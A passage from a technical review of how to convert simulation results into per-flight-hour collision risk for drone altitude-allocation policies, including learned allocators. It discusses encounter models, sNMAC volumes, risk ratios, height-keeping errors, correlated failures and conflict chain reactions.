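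| Ribeiro and colleagues | Choice of layer and timing of the move | Conflicts, losses of separation and their severity | 225 one-hour scenarios, three repetitions | 9 to 26 drones per km² | None described | Hand-written layer rules |
| Groot and colleagues | Speed and heading while changing layer | Conflicts and losses of separation per manoeuvre | Not stated | 55 drones per km² | None described | MVP |
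| Murthy and colleagues | Level during flight | Losses of separation per scenario | 100 runs of one scenario, plus 20 varied scenarios | 136 aircraft per scenario, varied in the 20 | None described | Round-robin rule |
| Sharifi and colleagues | Speed only | NMACs per episode, at 100 m | 300 episodes, or about 800 flight hours | 20 drones on four routes | Limited sensor range, but no errors described | Improved hand-written rules |

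None of these studies reports collisions per flight hour or a confidence bound on a collision rate (a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, given the number of events observed). Murthy et al. and Sharifi et al. report standard deviations, but these describe how much the results varied from run to run.

The absence of height errors matters especially for altitude policies. Murthy and colleagues count a loss of separation when two aircraft are less than 150 m apart in any direction, and their levels are 500 ft (152.4 m) apart. If one aircraft passes directly above another at the next level, a combined height error of 8 ft is enough to cause a loss of separation.

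## How is a risk per encounter converted into a risk per flight hour?

A target level of safety usually limits accidents or collisions per flight hour, but simulation studies tend to report losses of separation per scenario or near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode. Analysts get from such counts to an hourly rate by multiplying three factors:

accidents per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × NMACs per encounter × collisions per NMAC

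An encounter is a stretch of flight in which two aircraft come close enough that they could collide if nobody acted. Some encounters are much more dangerous than others, so the middle factor is an average over the mix:

NMACs per encounter = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …

where s is the share of encounters of one kind and p is the chance that an encounter of that kind ends in an NMAC. Over a city, one kind might be a drone slowly overtaking another in the same layer. Another might be a drone descending through crossing traffic.

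If the first factor is the number of encounters one drone has per hour, the result includes each collision twice, once for each drone. This gives a rate of aircraft accidents, the unit of the RVSM targets. Halving it gives the rate of distinct collisions, the unit of NASA's drone target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

### Counting encounters

For crewed aircraft, the encounter rate comes from radar data. In *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) searched nine months of American radar data and found about 407,000 encounters in 18 million flight hours, or about 0.02 per flight hour. They stress that this is a national average over all altitudes, places and times, and that a study of one region may need its own figure.

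A NASA study of 21 days in 2012, *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, found about 2.6 encounters per flight hour for aircraft on instrument flight plans, more than 100 times as many. It covered only traffic below 18,000 ft, but much of the gap probably comes from its broad definition of an encounter, which included any two aircraft within 2,000 ft vertically that were less than 4,000 ft apart or closing fast enough to be that close within roughly 100 seconds. The study also simulated about 20,000 drone flights a day among recorded aircraft flying by visual rules. Each drone encountered one of those aircraft about every 4.4 hours. The study did not analyse encounters between drones.

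Either definition is usable, provided that the next factor, NMACs per encounter, uses the same one. In *Preliminary Analysis of Separation Standards for Urban Air Mobility*, Lee, Abramson and colleagues show how much this matters by simulating a day of air taxi traffic over Dallas, with nearly 10,000 flights and no avoiding action. Across the range of separation minima they applied, air taxis lost separation from one another about twice per flight hour under the smallest and 26 times under the largest. With a vertical minimum of 450 ft, 25% of losses of separation became NMACs when the horizontal minimum was 1,000 ft, and about 5% did when it was 5,000 ft. The flights and NMACs were the same in both cases, so the percentage fell only because more harmless events counted as losses of separation.

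Researchers have no comparable radar record of dense drone traffic, so they must estimate its encounter rate by simulation. The rate depends heavily on traffic density. *Network Traffic Dynamics in Urban Low-Altitude Air Transport* (2026) simulated urban drone traffic and found that close approaches and avoidance manoeuvres became much more frequent once more than 121 drones were in the air.

### Encounter models

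To estimate how often an encounter becomes an NMAC, analysts simulate large numbers of encounters. An encounter model is a statistical model that generates realistic pairs of trajectories for this purpose. Kochenderfer and colleagues used two Bayesian networks, which record how the probabilities of different variables depend on one another (for example, how speed depends on altitude). The procedure has four steps:

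1. Draw a starting situation from the first network, including the altitude band, the speeds, climb rates and turn rates of both aircraft, and how far apart they will be at their closest point.
2. Use the second network to vary the climb and turn rates as the encounter unfolds.
3. Place the two aircraft so that they will pass at the chosen distance.
4. Simulate the encounter and record whether an NMAC occurs.

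Most real encounters are harmless, so drawing them at their natural frequency wastes computing time. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore suggest drawing mostly close ones. In their example, about 17% of the simulated encounters would be NMACs if nobody took avoiding action. Analysts then correct for the biased selection:

NMACs per encounter ≈ (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · xᵢ

N is the number of simulated encounters, and xᵢ is 1 if encounter i ended in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the frequency of such encounters in the radar data divided by their frequency in the simulated set. Without the weights, the 17% would look like the probability of an NMAC in a real encounter.

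Researchers have built encounter models since the early 1980s, mainly to test TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners. The models describe crewed aircraft because those were the aircraft on radar. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes two types. Correlated models generate both trajectories together, because a controller talking to the pilots may cause one aircraft to turn in response to the other. Uncorrelated models generate each trajectory separately and then combine them, which suits aircraft flying under visual flight rules without coordination.

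Neither type suits an altitude-allocation policy well. The correlated model of Kochenderfer and colleagues covers about the last minute before the closest approach and assumes that airspace structure and air traffic control have already failed to keep the aircraft apart. An allocator acts mostly before that minute. The model also omits local airspace structure, so it has no layers, and it generates only pairs of aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against using it to study conflict rates.

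Low altitude is a further difficulty. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) compares older models, which stop at 500 ft above the ground, with newer ones that use broadcast aircraft positions to reach down to 50 ft. The newer models still describe aeroplanes and helicopters. They contain no information about how much traffic there is, so they cannot supply the encounter rate. Many also assume that an aircraft behaves independently of others nearby, whereas an allocator that responds to traffic sets a drone's height partly according to the drones around it.

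Researchers have lacked large collections of drone flight records. In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2020) instead generate plausible drone flights from open geographic data. According to the 2025 review, developers rely on expert judgement where a new type of aircraft has too little data. Encounters designed to provoke avoidance manoeuvres may be unsuitable for testing a system meant to keep aircraft well apart, according to *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019). A traffic simulation with the allocator running is a more natural source of encounters for testing it.

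### What counts as a near mid-air collision between drones

In crewed aviation, simulations count an NMAC when two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, trace these distances to a 1983 TCAS safety study, which based them largely on the size of the aircraft that would carry TCAS.

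The NMAC volume is far too big for small drones. Weinert and colleagues simulated about 300,000 encounters between drones flying along routes in 16 American states and territories, and 76.8% of them were NMACs. Altitude layers also have almost no effect on whether an encounter counts as an NMAC. In the 25 ft layers that Groot and colleagues simulated, two drones crossing in neighbouring layers would have an NMAC even if both were exactly at their assigned altitudes.

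Weinert and colleagues propose a smaller volume, the sNMAC, for drones up to 25 ft wide and 12 ft high. The three candidates are 50 by 15 ft, 50 by 20 ft and 75 by 15 ft. They looked for the smallest volume in which no more than about one event in ten would be a collision, the ratio aviation has traditionally assumed for NMACs. With the 50 by 15 ft volume, 9.1% of the simulated encounters were sNMACs. The share ranged from 2.6% in New Hampshire to 15.2% in North Carolina, so the middle factor of the chain can vary almost sixfold with geography alone.

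Researchers disagree on whether every drone should have the same near midair collision volume. *On-Board equipment dependent Near Midair Collision volume definition for cooperative UAVs* (2022) makes the volume depend on the equipment a drone carries, while Weinert and colleagues keep it fixed and account for sensor errors separately. In *sNMAC-Initial*, the software behind the fixed-volume proposal, MIT Lincoln Laboratory leaves the final definition to bodies such as the FAA and standards organisations.

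The traditional figure of 0.1 collisions per NMAC is cautious for crewed aircraft. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, use 0.025 for two crewed aircraft and 0.0006 to 0.001 for a drone and a crewed aircraft. Both estimates assume the large volume.

A simple calculation shows where the 0.1 for drones comes from. If two identical drones pass at distances spread evenly over the volume, then

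collisions per NMAC ≈ (drone width / horizontal limit) × (drone height / vertical limit).

Weinert and colleagues considered drones 1 to 25 ft wide and 0.5 to 12 ft high. The midpoints of those ranges, 13 ft and 6.25 ft, give 0.26 × 0.42 ≈ 0.11 for the 50 by 15 ft volume. The table shows the results of the same formula for a small delivery drone and for the largest drone in the range.

| NMAC volume | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Collisions per NMAC: drones 5 ft wide, 1.5 ft high | Collisions per NMAC: drones 25 ft wide, 12 ft high |
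|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aviation | 500 ft | 100 ft | 0.00015 | 0.006 |
| Smaller volume tried by Lee and colleagues | 100 ft | 20 ft | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| sNMAC candidate | 75 ft | 15 ft | 0.007 | 0.27 |
| sNMAC candidate | 50 ft | 20 ft | 0.0075 | 0.3 |
| sNMAC candidate | 50 ft | 15 ft | 0.01 | 0.4 |

For small delivery drones, assuming 0.1 collisions per NMAC would overstate the collision rate about tenfold even with the smallest NMAC volume, and more than 600-fold with the volume used for crewed aircraft.

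However, these figures assume that drones pass at random heights, and altitude layers prevent that. If two 1.5 ft tall drones in the same layer hold their assigned height closely enough to always overlap vertically, the vertical part of the formula becomes 1. The probability for the 50 by 15 ft volume then rises from 0.01 back to 0.1. Height errors of several feet would give a probability between these two values.

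The Dallas simulation seems to show this effect. When Lee and colleagues shrank the NMAC volume from 500 by 100 ft to 100 by 20 ft, en-route NMACs between air taxis fell by about 80%, from one every 50 minutes to one every 4.5 hours. The expected fall would be 96% if the aircraft passed at random horizontal and vertical distances, but 80% if nearly all the pairs were at about the same height, so that only the horizontal limit mattered.

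### The risk ratio

Developers of collision avoidance systems usually report a risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. For example, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, compared two ways for an Amazon delivery drone to avoid a crewed aircraft. They simulated the same fixed set of encounters with each method and divided the number of collisions or unsafe passes by the number when the drone did nothing. Steering away from the geometric plane in which the other aircraft was likely to be worked substantially better than steering away from its single most likely position.

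This measure suits a system that acts only in the last seconds. By then the encounter has already begun, so the system has little influence on how many encounters there are or what kind. If the encounter rate and the number of collisions per NMAC are the same with and without the system, they cancel:

(encounter rate × NMACs per encounter with system × collisions per NMAC) / (encounter rate × NMACs per encounter without system × collisions per NMAC) = risk ratio

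Developers can therefore compare systems without knowing how busy the airspace will be.

The American standard ASTM F3442 requires a risk ratio of at most 0.30 when a drone meets a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position. Underhill and colleagues multiply this ratio by their figure of 0.0006 to 0.001 collisions per NMAC, which gives 0.00018 to 0.0003 collisions for every NMAC that would have happened without the system. In their simulations, the corresponding figure for two pilots looking out for each other is 0.0001 to 0.006. They conclude that drones meeting the standard would be at least as safe in such encounters as crewed aircraft are now.

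Underhill and colleagues also argue that requirements for avoidance systems should not rest solely on encounter rates, because pilots must give way however rarely aircraft meet. That is a good reason to judge an avoidance system per encounter, but the result is still not comparable with a limit per flight hour, because a drone that has ten times as many equally dangerous encounters will have ten times as many collisions at the same risk ratio.

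A risk ratio counts some of the harm a system causes. Underhill and colleagues divide the ratio into an unresolved part, for NMACs the system failed to prevent, and an induced part, for NMACs that would not have happened without it. Suppose a set of encounters contains 100 NMACs when nobody acts. If the system prevents 75 of them but causes five new ones elsewhere in the set, the risk ratio is 0.30, of which 0.05 is induced.

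But the induced part covers only encounters already in the set. If a drone climbs to avoid one aircraft and meets a third a minute later, a test on isolated pairs doesn't include the second encounter. Callari and colleagues confine the drone's manoeuvres to a tube a few tens of metres across, partly because straying further among other drones could create secondary conflicts.

In sparse traffic this omission may hardly matter. In the NASA encounter study, manoeuvres to separate drones from aircraft on instrument flight plans raised the drones' rate of encounters with aircraft flying by visual rules by only about 1%. But each drone made such a manoeuvre once every 13.75 flight hours on average. The aircraft under Murthy and colleagues' learned policy climbed about every 55 seconds, or about 900 times as often, so the NASA result is weak evidence about an allocator of that kind.

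Dense traffic can give a different result. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes simulations in which one avoidance method took inefficient routes. At 40 take-offs per square kilometre per hour, these routes shifted the mix towards encounters with several aircraft at once, which are more likely to end in an NMAC.

If a system changes the number of encounters but not their mix, a simple correction is enough:

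change in hourly risk = (encounter rate with system / encounter rate without system) × risk ratio

With a risk ratio of 0.30, a system that tripled the encounter rate would reduce the hourly risk by only 10%. If the mix of encounters also changes, analysts need to simulate the whole traffic flow with and without the system and compare the hourly rates directly.

*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) comes closer to this approach. It reports NMACs and estimated collisions per flight hour for simulated air taxis, and its risk ratio compares collisions under conflict management with those without intervention. However, the collision estimate includes an assumed risk ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X, an airborne avoidance system that the simulation did not model and ICAO's convention would exclude. Without this factor, the estimated collision rate would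 be 200 times higher.

### How a safer policy can look worse

This example uses invented numbers to compare two policies. Under policy A, each drone has three encounters per flight hour, and each encounter has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of becoming an NMAC. Under policy B, each drone has one encounter per flight hour, with a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of it becoming an NMAC. Under both policies, one NMAC in ten is a collision.

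| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per aircraft flight hour | 3 | 1 |
| NMACs per encounter | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Collisions per NMAC | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aircraft accidents per flight hour | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Distinct collisions per flight hour | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Multiple of a target of 10⁻⁷ collisions | 30 | 25 |

Policy B's collision risk per encounter is two and a half times the other policy's, but it causes 17% fewer collisions per flight hour. Both policies' collision rates are far above the target.

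This can happen when a policy prevents mainly mild encounters. Suppose the three encounters under policy A are two slow overtakings, each with a 5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of an NMAC, and one crossing with a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance. The average is 2 × 10⁻⁵, as in the table. Policy B removes the two overtakings and leaves only the crossing, so the average per encounter rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ even though the crossing is no more dangerous than before.

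A policy can also reduce its average risk per encounter by creating more low-risk encounters. An allocator that matched policy A but created three more slow overtakings per hour would have 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ NMACs per encounter instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but 25% more collisions per flight hour. A ranking by results per encounter would place it ahead of both A and B.

The ranking of A and B is sensitive to the encounter rate, since policy B would be the more dangerous one if it caused more than 1.2 encounters per hour instead of one. The number of collisions per NMAC does not affect the ranking as long as it is the same for both, but it strongly affects whether they meet the target. With the value of 0.01 calculated above for small delivery drones, the risk would be 3 times the target under policy A and 2.5 times under policy B.

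Even the hourly rate can make the wrong policy look safer if one policy makes flights longer. If policy B prevented encounters by sending drones on detours that added more than 20% to each delivery's flight time, it would cause fewer collisions per flight hour than policy A but more per delivery.

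## Which assumptions of the collision risk model fail for a learned allocator?

The RVSM model multiplies a vertical overlap probability by a passing frequency. For airliners, analysts can measure the two separately, using aircraft monitoring for height errors and traffic records for passings, and neither depends much on the separation rule under assessment. An allocator that moves drones between layers in response to traffic makes the two dependent, because it influences both which drones pass one another and their vertical separation when they pass. Small drones also hold height less predictably than airliners, however their layers are assigned.

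### Height errors

Airliners at RVSM levels have approved and monitored altimetry, and all set their altimeters to the same standard pressure. A change in the weather therefore moves neighbouring aircraft up or down together and barely changes the distance between them.

Small drones have no equivalent approval and no agreed reference for height. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Vertical Challenge of Low-Altitude Economy*, point out that crewed aircraft use air pressure, maps use mean sea level and obstacle avoidance uses height above the ground. Of two major drone management systems in China, one uses the national sea-level datum and the other uses "true height", which is similar to height above the ground. Converting between references adds further error. Yan and colleagues compared five terrain models with the listed elevations of airports and found an average difference of between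 4.8 and 5.8 m, depending on the model.

Barometers need a current local pressure setting. Daily average pressure at Hong Kong's airport ranged from 986 to 1,036 hectopascals (hPa) between 1997 and 2024, which corresponds to roughly 410 m of apparent height. Even with a current setting, some error remains because airports round the pressure down to a whole hectopascal. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) calculates that this rounding can shift the indicated altitude by more than 8 m. The shift is harmless if every drone uses the same rounded setting, but it takes up part of the separation if one drone uses the airport's figure and its neighbour calibrates at its own take-off point.

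To measure the errors that remain, Yan and colleagues used flight logs from multicopters running PX4, an open-source autopilot. They took the true height from an onboard satellite positioning system accurate to a few centimetres. After they removed each flight's starting bias, the errors in barometric height had a standard deviation of 3.98 m. They give 0.53 m for ordinary satellite positioning, but this is the receiver's own estimate of its vertical error, which they did not check against the true height. They describe this figure as typical of good satellite visibility. It may be much too low for a city centre, where tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals.

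They then calculated how far apart layers must be:

S = 5.3 · √2 · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of one drone's height error, √2 accounts for there being two drones, and 5.3 is the multiple they chose for a target of 10⁻⁷. The spacings they report are slightly larger than the formula gives.

| Height source | Standard deviation | Spacing from the formula | Spacing reported | Layers that fit below 120 m at the reported spacing |
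|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer | 3.98 m | 30 m | 32 m | 3 |
| Satellite | 0.53 m | 4 m | 6 m | 20 |

These spacings are probably too small, because the formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve. The analysis for the African RVSM plan used a double exponential, which has thicker tails, for flight technical error. For drones half a metre tall in layers 32 m apart, a bell curve with the barometric standard deviation gives an overlap probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. A double exponential with the same standard deviation gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 1,900 times as high, and the layers would have to be about 47 m apart to reduce the probability to 10⁻⁷.

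The logs also measure only errors in the drones' height estimates and leave out flight technical error, such as when gusts push a drone off its commanded height. Yan and colleagues also apply the 10⁻⁷ to the overlap probability instead of to collisions per flight hour. The two are roughly equal if a drone passes directly above or below another once per flight hour, but at ten passes an hour, the collision rate would be ten times higher.

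Some simulations use layers much thinner than any of these figures would allow for barometers. *Improving Safety of Vertical Manoeuvres in a Layered Airspace* (Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used layers 25 ft (7.6 m) thick, with a transition layer of the same thickness between cruising layers. If barometric errors were independent and as large as those in the PX4 logs, a drone in the middle of a transition layer and one in the middle of the cruising layer above it would be in the wrong vertical order about 9% of the time.

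This assumption is the easiest of the six to repair. Yan and colleagues propose that all low-altitude traffic use height above the ellipsoid, a mathematical approximation of the Earth's shape that satellite receivers already use. Crewed aircraft would still fly by pressure, so someone would have to convert between the two. ICARUS, a European research project, proposed areas with a common altitude reference and a conversion service. According to CORDIS, the project found that several things were still missing, including calibrated barometers, more pressure stations on the ground, certified satellite receivers and further work on detecting bad satellite data in real time. Drones routinely log their flights, so an operator could collect height-keeping data from its whole fleet instead of waiting for aircraft to pass over a monitoring station, as is done with airliners.

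### Passing frequency

For RVSM, analysts could treat passing frequency as a property of the traffic, so Moek and Smeltink could reasonably use passings counted at the old flight levels.

With an allocator, passing frequency depends on the allocation policy being tested. Retraining the policy or changing a reward weight can alter passing frequency overnight, even if demand stays the same. In Murthy and colleagues' simulations of Austin, a somewhat higher weight on noise gathered the aircraft at a single level. Estimates of passing frequency based on traffic counts taken before the allocator was introduced could therefore be too high or too low.

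The conflict-count model of Sunil and colleagues offers a partial repair, because it calculates conflicts from quantities that an allocator controls. Written so that layers can differ from one another, the number of conflicts at any moment is

C = Σⱼ pⱼ · Nⱼ(Nⱼ − 1)/2 + q · Nc · Nv + r · Nv(Nv − 1)/2

where Nⱼ is the number of drones cruising in layer j, Nc is the total number cruising and Nv is the number changing layer. The probabilities that a pair is in conflict are pⱼ for two drones cruising in layer j, q for one cruising and one changing layer, and r for two changing layer.

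The first term penalises crowding. If the allocator puts 40 of 80 drones in one of eight layers and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven, 875 pairs share a layer, compared with 360 when all 80 are spread evenly.

The other terms show how frequent level changes increase collision risk. The next table assumes 80 drones, with the cruising drones spread evenly over eight layers.

| Drones changing layer | Pairs cruising in the same layer | Pairs with one cruising and one changing | Pairs with both changing |
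|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 323 | 304 | 6 |
| 16 | 224 | 1,024 | 120 |

A drone that is changing layer is near the height of only some of the others at any moment, but it closes on them almost five times as fast as drones in a 45-degree layer close on each other. If each layer is as thick as the vertical minimum, these effects roughly cancel, and the model's formulas make q and r about 1.2 times p, even without counting vertical speed. Quadrupling the number of drones changing layer would then multiply the number of conflicts by about 2.3. An allocator that improves the sorting by moving more drones makes the airspace safer only if the better sorting prevents more conflicts than the extra layer changes add.

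The model predicted conflicts between cruising airliners to within about 10% in its main tests. It was less accurate for climbing and descending aircraft, and became less so as climbs steepened. At a climb angle of 5.6 degrees, it predicted about 1.7 times as many conflicts between cruising and climbing or descending aircraft as the simulation produced. Sunil and colleagues attribute this mainly to the empty airspace above and below the simulated region. Drones that climb vertically are well outside the range they tested, and the derivation would need an extra step to cover them. Speed differences are easier to handle. When ground speeds varied between 350 and 450 knots, accuracy for cruising aircraft in 45-degree layers fell from 99% to 89%, but calculating the average relative speed numerically restored it.

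A more basic limitation is that the model assumes aircraft are spread at random within each layer, whereas an allocator that reacts to nearby traffic makes their positions depend on one another. The formula will overestimate conflicts if the allocator steers drones towards gaps, and underestimate them if it sends several drones to the same gap. An operator could still use the formula as a check by entering the observed number of drones in each layer and comparing the prediction with the conflicts counted. A large discrepancy would show that the allocator arranges traffic in ways the average numbers do not capture.

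### Independent errors

The RVSM model assumes that one aircraft's height error is unrelated to another's. This is plausible for airliners because they have separate altimeters, crews and maintenance histories. Drones under one allocator may share a policy, a pressure setting and a feed of position data, which could make their height errors related.

Sharing a height error is actually helpful. If both drones fly 5 m too high, the distance between them does not change. When the two errors have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

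σ · √(2(1 − ρ)).

For the barometric errors from the PX4 logs, the formula of Yan and colleagues gives a spacing of 30 m if the errors are independent and 21 m if their correlation is 0.5. Assuming independence overestimates the risk for errors of this kind.

Shared errors in deciding where to fly are more dangerous. If two drones with identical policies are in crowded layers on either side of an empty one, both may move into it at the same moment. In the Austin simulations, the policy's input included each neighbour's previous action, but that reveals a move only once it has begun. A delayed or frozen data feed could cause every drone in a neighbourhood to make the same mistake.

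Common causes also weaken the usual argument for combining safety functions. In *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems*, Brooker (2002) examined how to prove the safety of a scheme in which pilots would use onboard equipment to take over separation from controllers. Because nobody can demonstrate a target such as 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour by counting accidents, Brooker proposed dividing the system into parts that each reduce risk by a factor of 100 or 1,000 and multiplying the factors. This is valid only if the parts fail independently, and Brooker stressed the need to understand failures common to the separation equipment and the collision avoidance system behind it.

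Multiplying two systems' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often both fail, even if they share only a small weakness. Suppose an allocator and a separate conflict monitor each fail in one case in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in one case in a million. But if 5% of each one's failures come from a fault in a data feed they share, both fail in about 51 cases in a million.

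The assumption that vertical and horizontal overlap are independent is also doubtful. The RVSM model multiplies their probabilities because an airliner's altimeter error doesn't depend on which aircraft are passing below. An allocator, however, changes a drone's height because other drones are nearby, so the risk depends on the probability of vertical overlap given horizontal overlap. This should be lower than the overall probability of vertical overlap when the allocator works, so the product overestimates the risk, but it can be much higher when the allocator acts on false positions.

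Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, show how to carry such errors through the decision logic instead of treating them separately. They added random errors to the positions and velocities that drones share and calculated how often software would still detect a conflict. The software detected a loss of separation less than half the time when it was due exactly at the limit of the look-ahead time, but had more chances to detect it as the drones approached each other. These errors matter more for drones than for airliners because drones typically keep only 50 to 200 m apart horizontally, while airliners keep about five nautical miles apart.

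Repeated conflict checks help less when the same error persists from one check to the next. If each of five checks has an independent 50% chance of detecting the conflict, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. But if the failure comes from a constant offset in one drone's reported position, all five may fail. Rahman and colleagues modelled the errors as zero-mean noise, which does not represent a constant offset or a frozen feed. They suggest adjusting the look-ahead time and the size of the protected zone around each drone to reach a target level of safety. For an allocator, that adjustment would also have to cover errors that persist or are shared by several drones.

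### Averages over a year and a region

A TLS is a long-term average. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024), for example, compares the risk in five flight information regions over all of 2023 with the target of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Averaging is reasonable for airliners because their traffic is fairly regular and each aircraft flies through many parts of the airspace. Brooker notes that risk in particular places can differ from the average, although large differences would not be acceptable in aviation.

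Drone traffic may be much more uneven, rising sharply at mealtimes and clustering around delivery hubs. Suppose 20 drones are in the air over a district for 23 hours of the day and 200 for the other hour. If the collision rate per flight hour is proportional to the number of drones, the busy hour accounts for 30% of the flight hours but 81% of the expected collisions. A drone flying in the busy hour has 2.7 times the day's average risk per flight hour and ten times the risk of a drone in a quiet hour.

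The average still gives the right annual total if the data include the rush hour. If an analyst instead calculates the risk from the average number of drones in the air, the total will be too low by a factor of 2.7. In either case, a single figure for the city does not show the risk to people who live under the busiest routes.

A learned policy makes the averaging problem worse because its mistakes may be spread unevenly over its flight hours. It may perform well in ordinary traffic and badly in situations that training hardly covered, such as a festival or a sudden storm that sends every drone home at once. A year of mostly ordinary traffic would dilute the effect of a few very dangerous hours on the average. Risk can also be concentrated in particular places. Brooker expected breaches of separation to cluster where aircraft leaving freely chosen routes funnel back into conventional airspace.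 The equivalent for drones would be the approach to a hub.

Keeping the detail that averaging discards would partly remedy this. *Collision Risk Model for High-Density Airspaces* (Saez Nieto) describes a model that uses the trajectories aircraft actually flew to record both where and how often encounters occur. For an allocator, those trajectories would have to come from traffic it controlled. An authority could also adapt ICAO's practice of using the busiest three neighbouring control centres by setting a limit for the busiest hour over the busiest square kilometre.

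### Treating pairs separately

The RVSM model adds up the risk from pairs of aircraft, which assumes that what happens between two of them doesn't affect a third. At high altitude, airliners are usually far enough apart for this assumption to hold. In dense drone traffic, moving a drone out of a crowded layer may overcrowd the layer that receives it, so that the allocator has to move a second drone.

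Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2018), in *CAMDA*, describe a way to measure such chains. The analyst simulates the same traffic with and without conflict resolution and calculates the domino effect parameter:

DEP = (conflicts with resolution / conflicts without resolution) − 1

A value of 0.5 means that the manoeuvres add, on balance, one conflict for every two that would have happened without them. As density rises, aircraft have less room to manoeuvre and the parameter grows at an increasing rate. The CAMDA method defines the maximum theoretical capacity of an airspace as the density at which this growth becomes infinite. At that density, all aircraft are linked in one endless chain of conflicts and none can continue to its destination.

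The rise is so abrupt because each new conflict needs its own resolution, which can cause more conflicts. Suppose each resolution causes an average of k new conflicts. Each original conflict then leads to k + k² + k³ + … = k/(1 − k) further ones, provided k is below 1. If k is proportional to traffic density, doubling the traffic raises k from 0.4 to 0.8. The number of further conflicts per original one then rises sixfold, from 0.67 to 4. A calculation based on separate pairs of drones omits these further conflicts, so it underestimates the risk most where traffic is densest.

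Tests of learned policies have shown the early part of this effect. In simulations by Groot and colleagues, drones under every layer-change policy had more conflicts per manoeuvre but fewer losses of separation than drones that took no avoiding action. Two of the learned policies added fewer conflicts than the rule-based method with the same controls, perhaps because they could act before a conflict developed. A full chain reaction was impossible in these simulations because the cruising drones never gave way and so could not pass a disturbance on.

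CAMDA combines formulas with simulations at relatively low density, so it needs little computation to estimate the density at which conflict chains would get out of control. Sunil and colleagues worked it out for airliners on direct routes without layers, although they say the framework can be adapted to other designs. The method assumes that resolving conflicts does not change the probability that a pair of aircraft is in conflict, but an allocator tries to change that probability. The parameter also counts only the net increase in conflicts, so it would be zero if an allocator removed 60 mild conflicts and created 60 dangerous ones. Besides comparing the totals, analysts would need to trace which level change led to which conflict and how close the drones came.

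### Mistakes by the allocator

RVSM assessments treat large height deviations as departures from the intended level. When an allocator makes a mistake, the drone may fly at exactly the level it was given, even though another drone is there. Monitoring how well drones hold their heights would not reveal this mistake.

Brooker draws a similar distinction between two kinds of risk. "Position Integrity" fails when navigation or surveillance equipment gives badly wrong positions, so the aircraft is in the "wrong place on right flight path". "Reasonable Intent" fails when a controller or pilot does something that a competent colleague would not have considered reasonable, so the aircraft is in the "right place on wrong flight path".

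Brooker argues that most of the risk budget should go to Reasonable Intent. None of the incidents in the British reports for 2000 on aircraft that came too close together arose from radar inaccuracy or normal altimetry. Most came from failures in procedures, rules or communication by pilots and controllers. The African results also support this, since aircraft at wrong levels contributed far more risk than normal height errors.

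Reasonable Intent does not fit an allocator perfectly. Brooker treats it as mainly a matter of human behaviour, and says that equipment performance would become much more important if equipment carried out its own solutions to conflicts. There is also no profession of competent allocators whose judgement could define what is reasonable. A workable substitute might be to call an assignment wrong if it creates a conflict that a simple reference rule with the same information would have avoided.

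Better height-keeping makes mistakes of this kind more dangerous. If two drones half a metre tall are wrongly at the same level, errors of the size in the PX4 logs give the following chances that they are in vertical overlap at a given moment:

| Height source | Standard deviation | Chance of vertical overlap at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer | 3.98 m | 7% |
| Satellite | 0.53 m | 50% |

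Switching from barometers to satellites would allow much thinner layers, but it would also make a wrong assignment about seven times as likely to end in a collision. Brooker found a similar effect for airliners. If aircraft that had significantly breached separation were randomly positioned within the breached zone and nobody reacted, about one breach in 2,705 would end in a collision. Brooker's estimate rises to one in 470 because aircraft keep accurately to a few flight levels.

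Brooker's proposed model suits an allocator better than the RVSM one because it starts from breaches of separation, whatever caused them:

collision rate = rate of significant breaches × collisions per breach if nobody reacts × probability that later barriers fail

Like the conditional method in the African assessment, this approach avoids multiplying mistakes by an average passing frequency. Using the average would understate the risk from an allocator, because an allocator tends to move drones where there is other traffic.

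The model can also be used to calculate how many mistakes a target allows. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour, one breach in 100 would end in a collision if nobody reacted, and later barriers fail one time in ten. The allocator may then cause one breach every 10,000 flight hours. ICAO's convention gives no credit for collision avoidance equipment, so if that equipment is the only later barrier, the allocator may cause only a tenth as many breaches, or one every 100,000 hours. Brooker disagrees with the convention, arguing that the TLS was always meant for the whole system, including its last-resort alerts.

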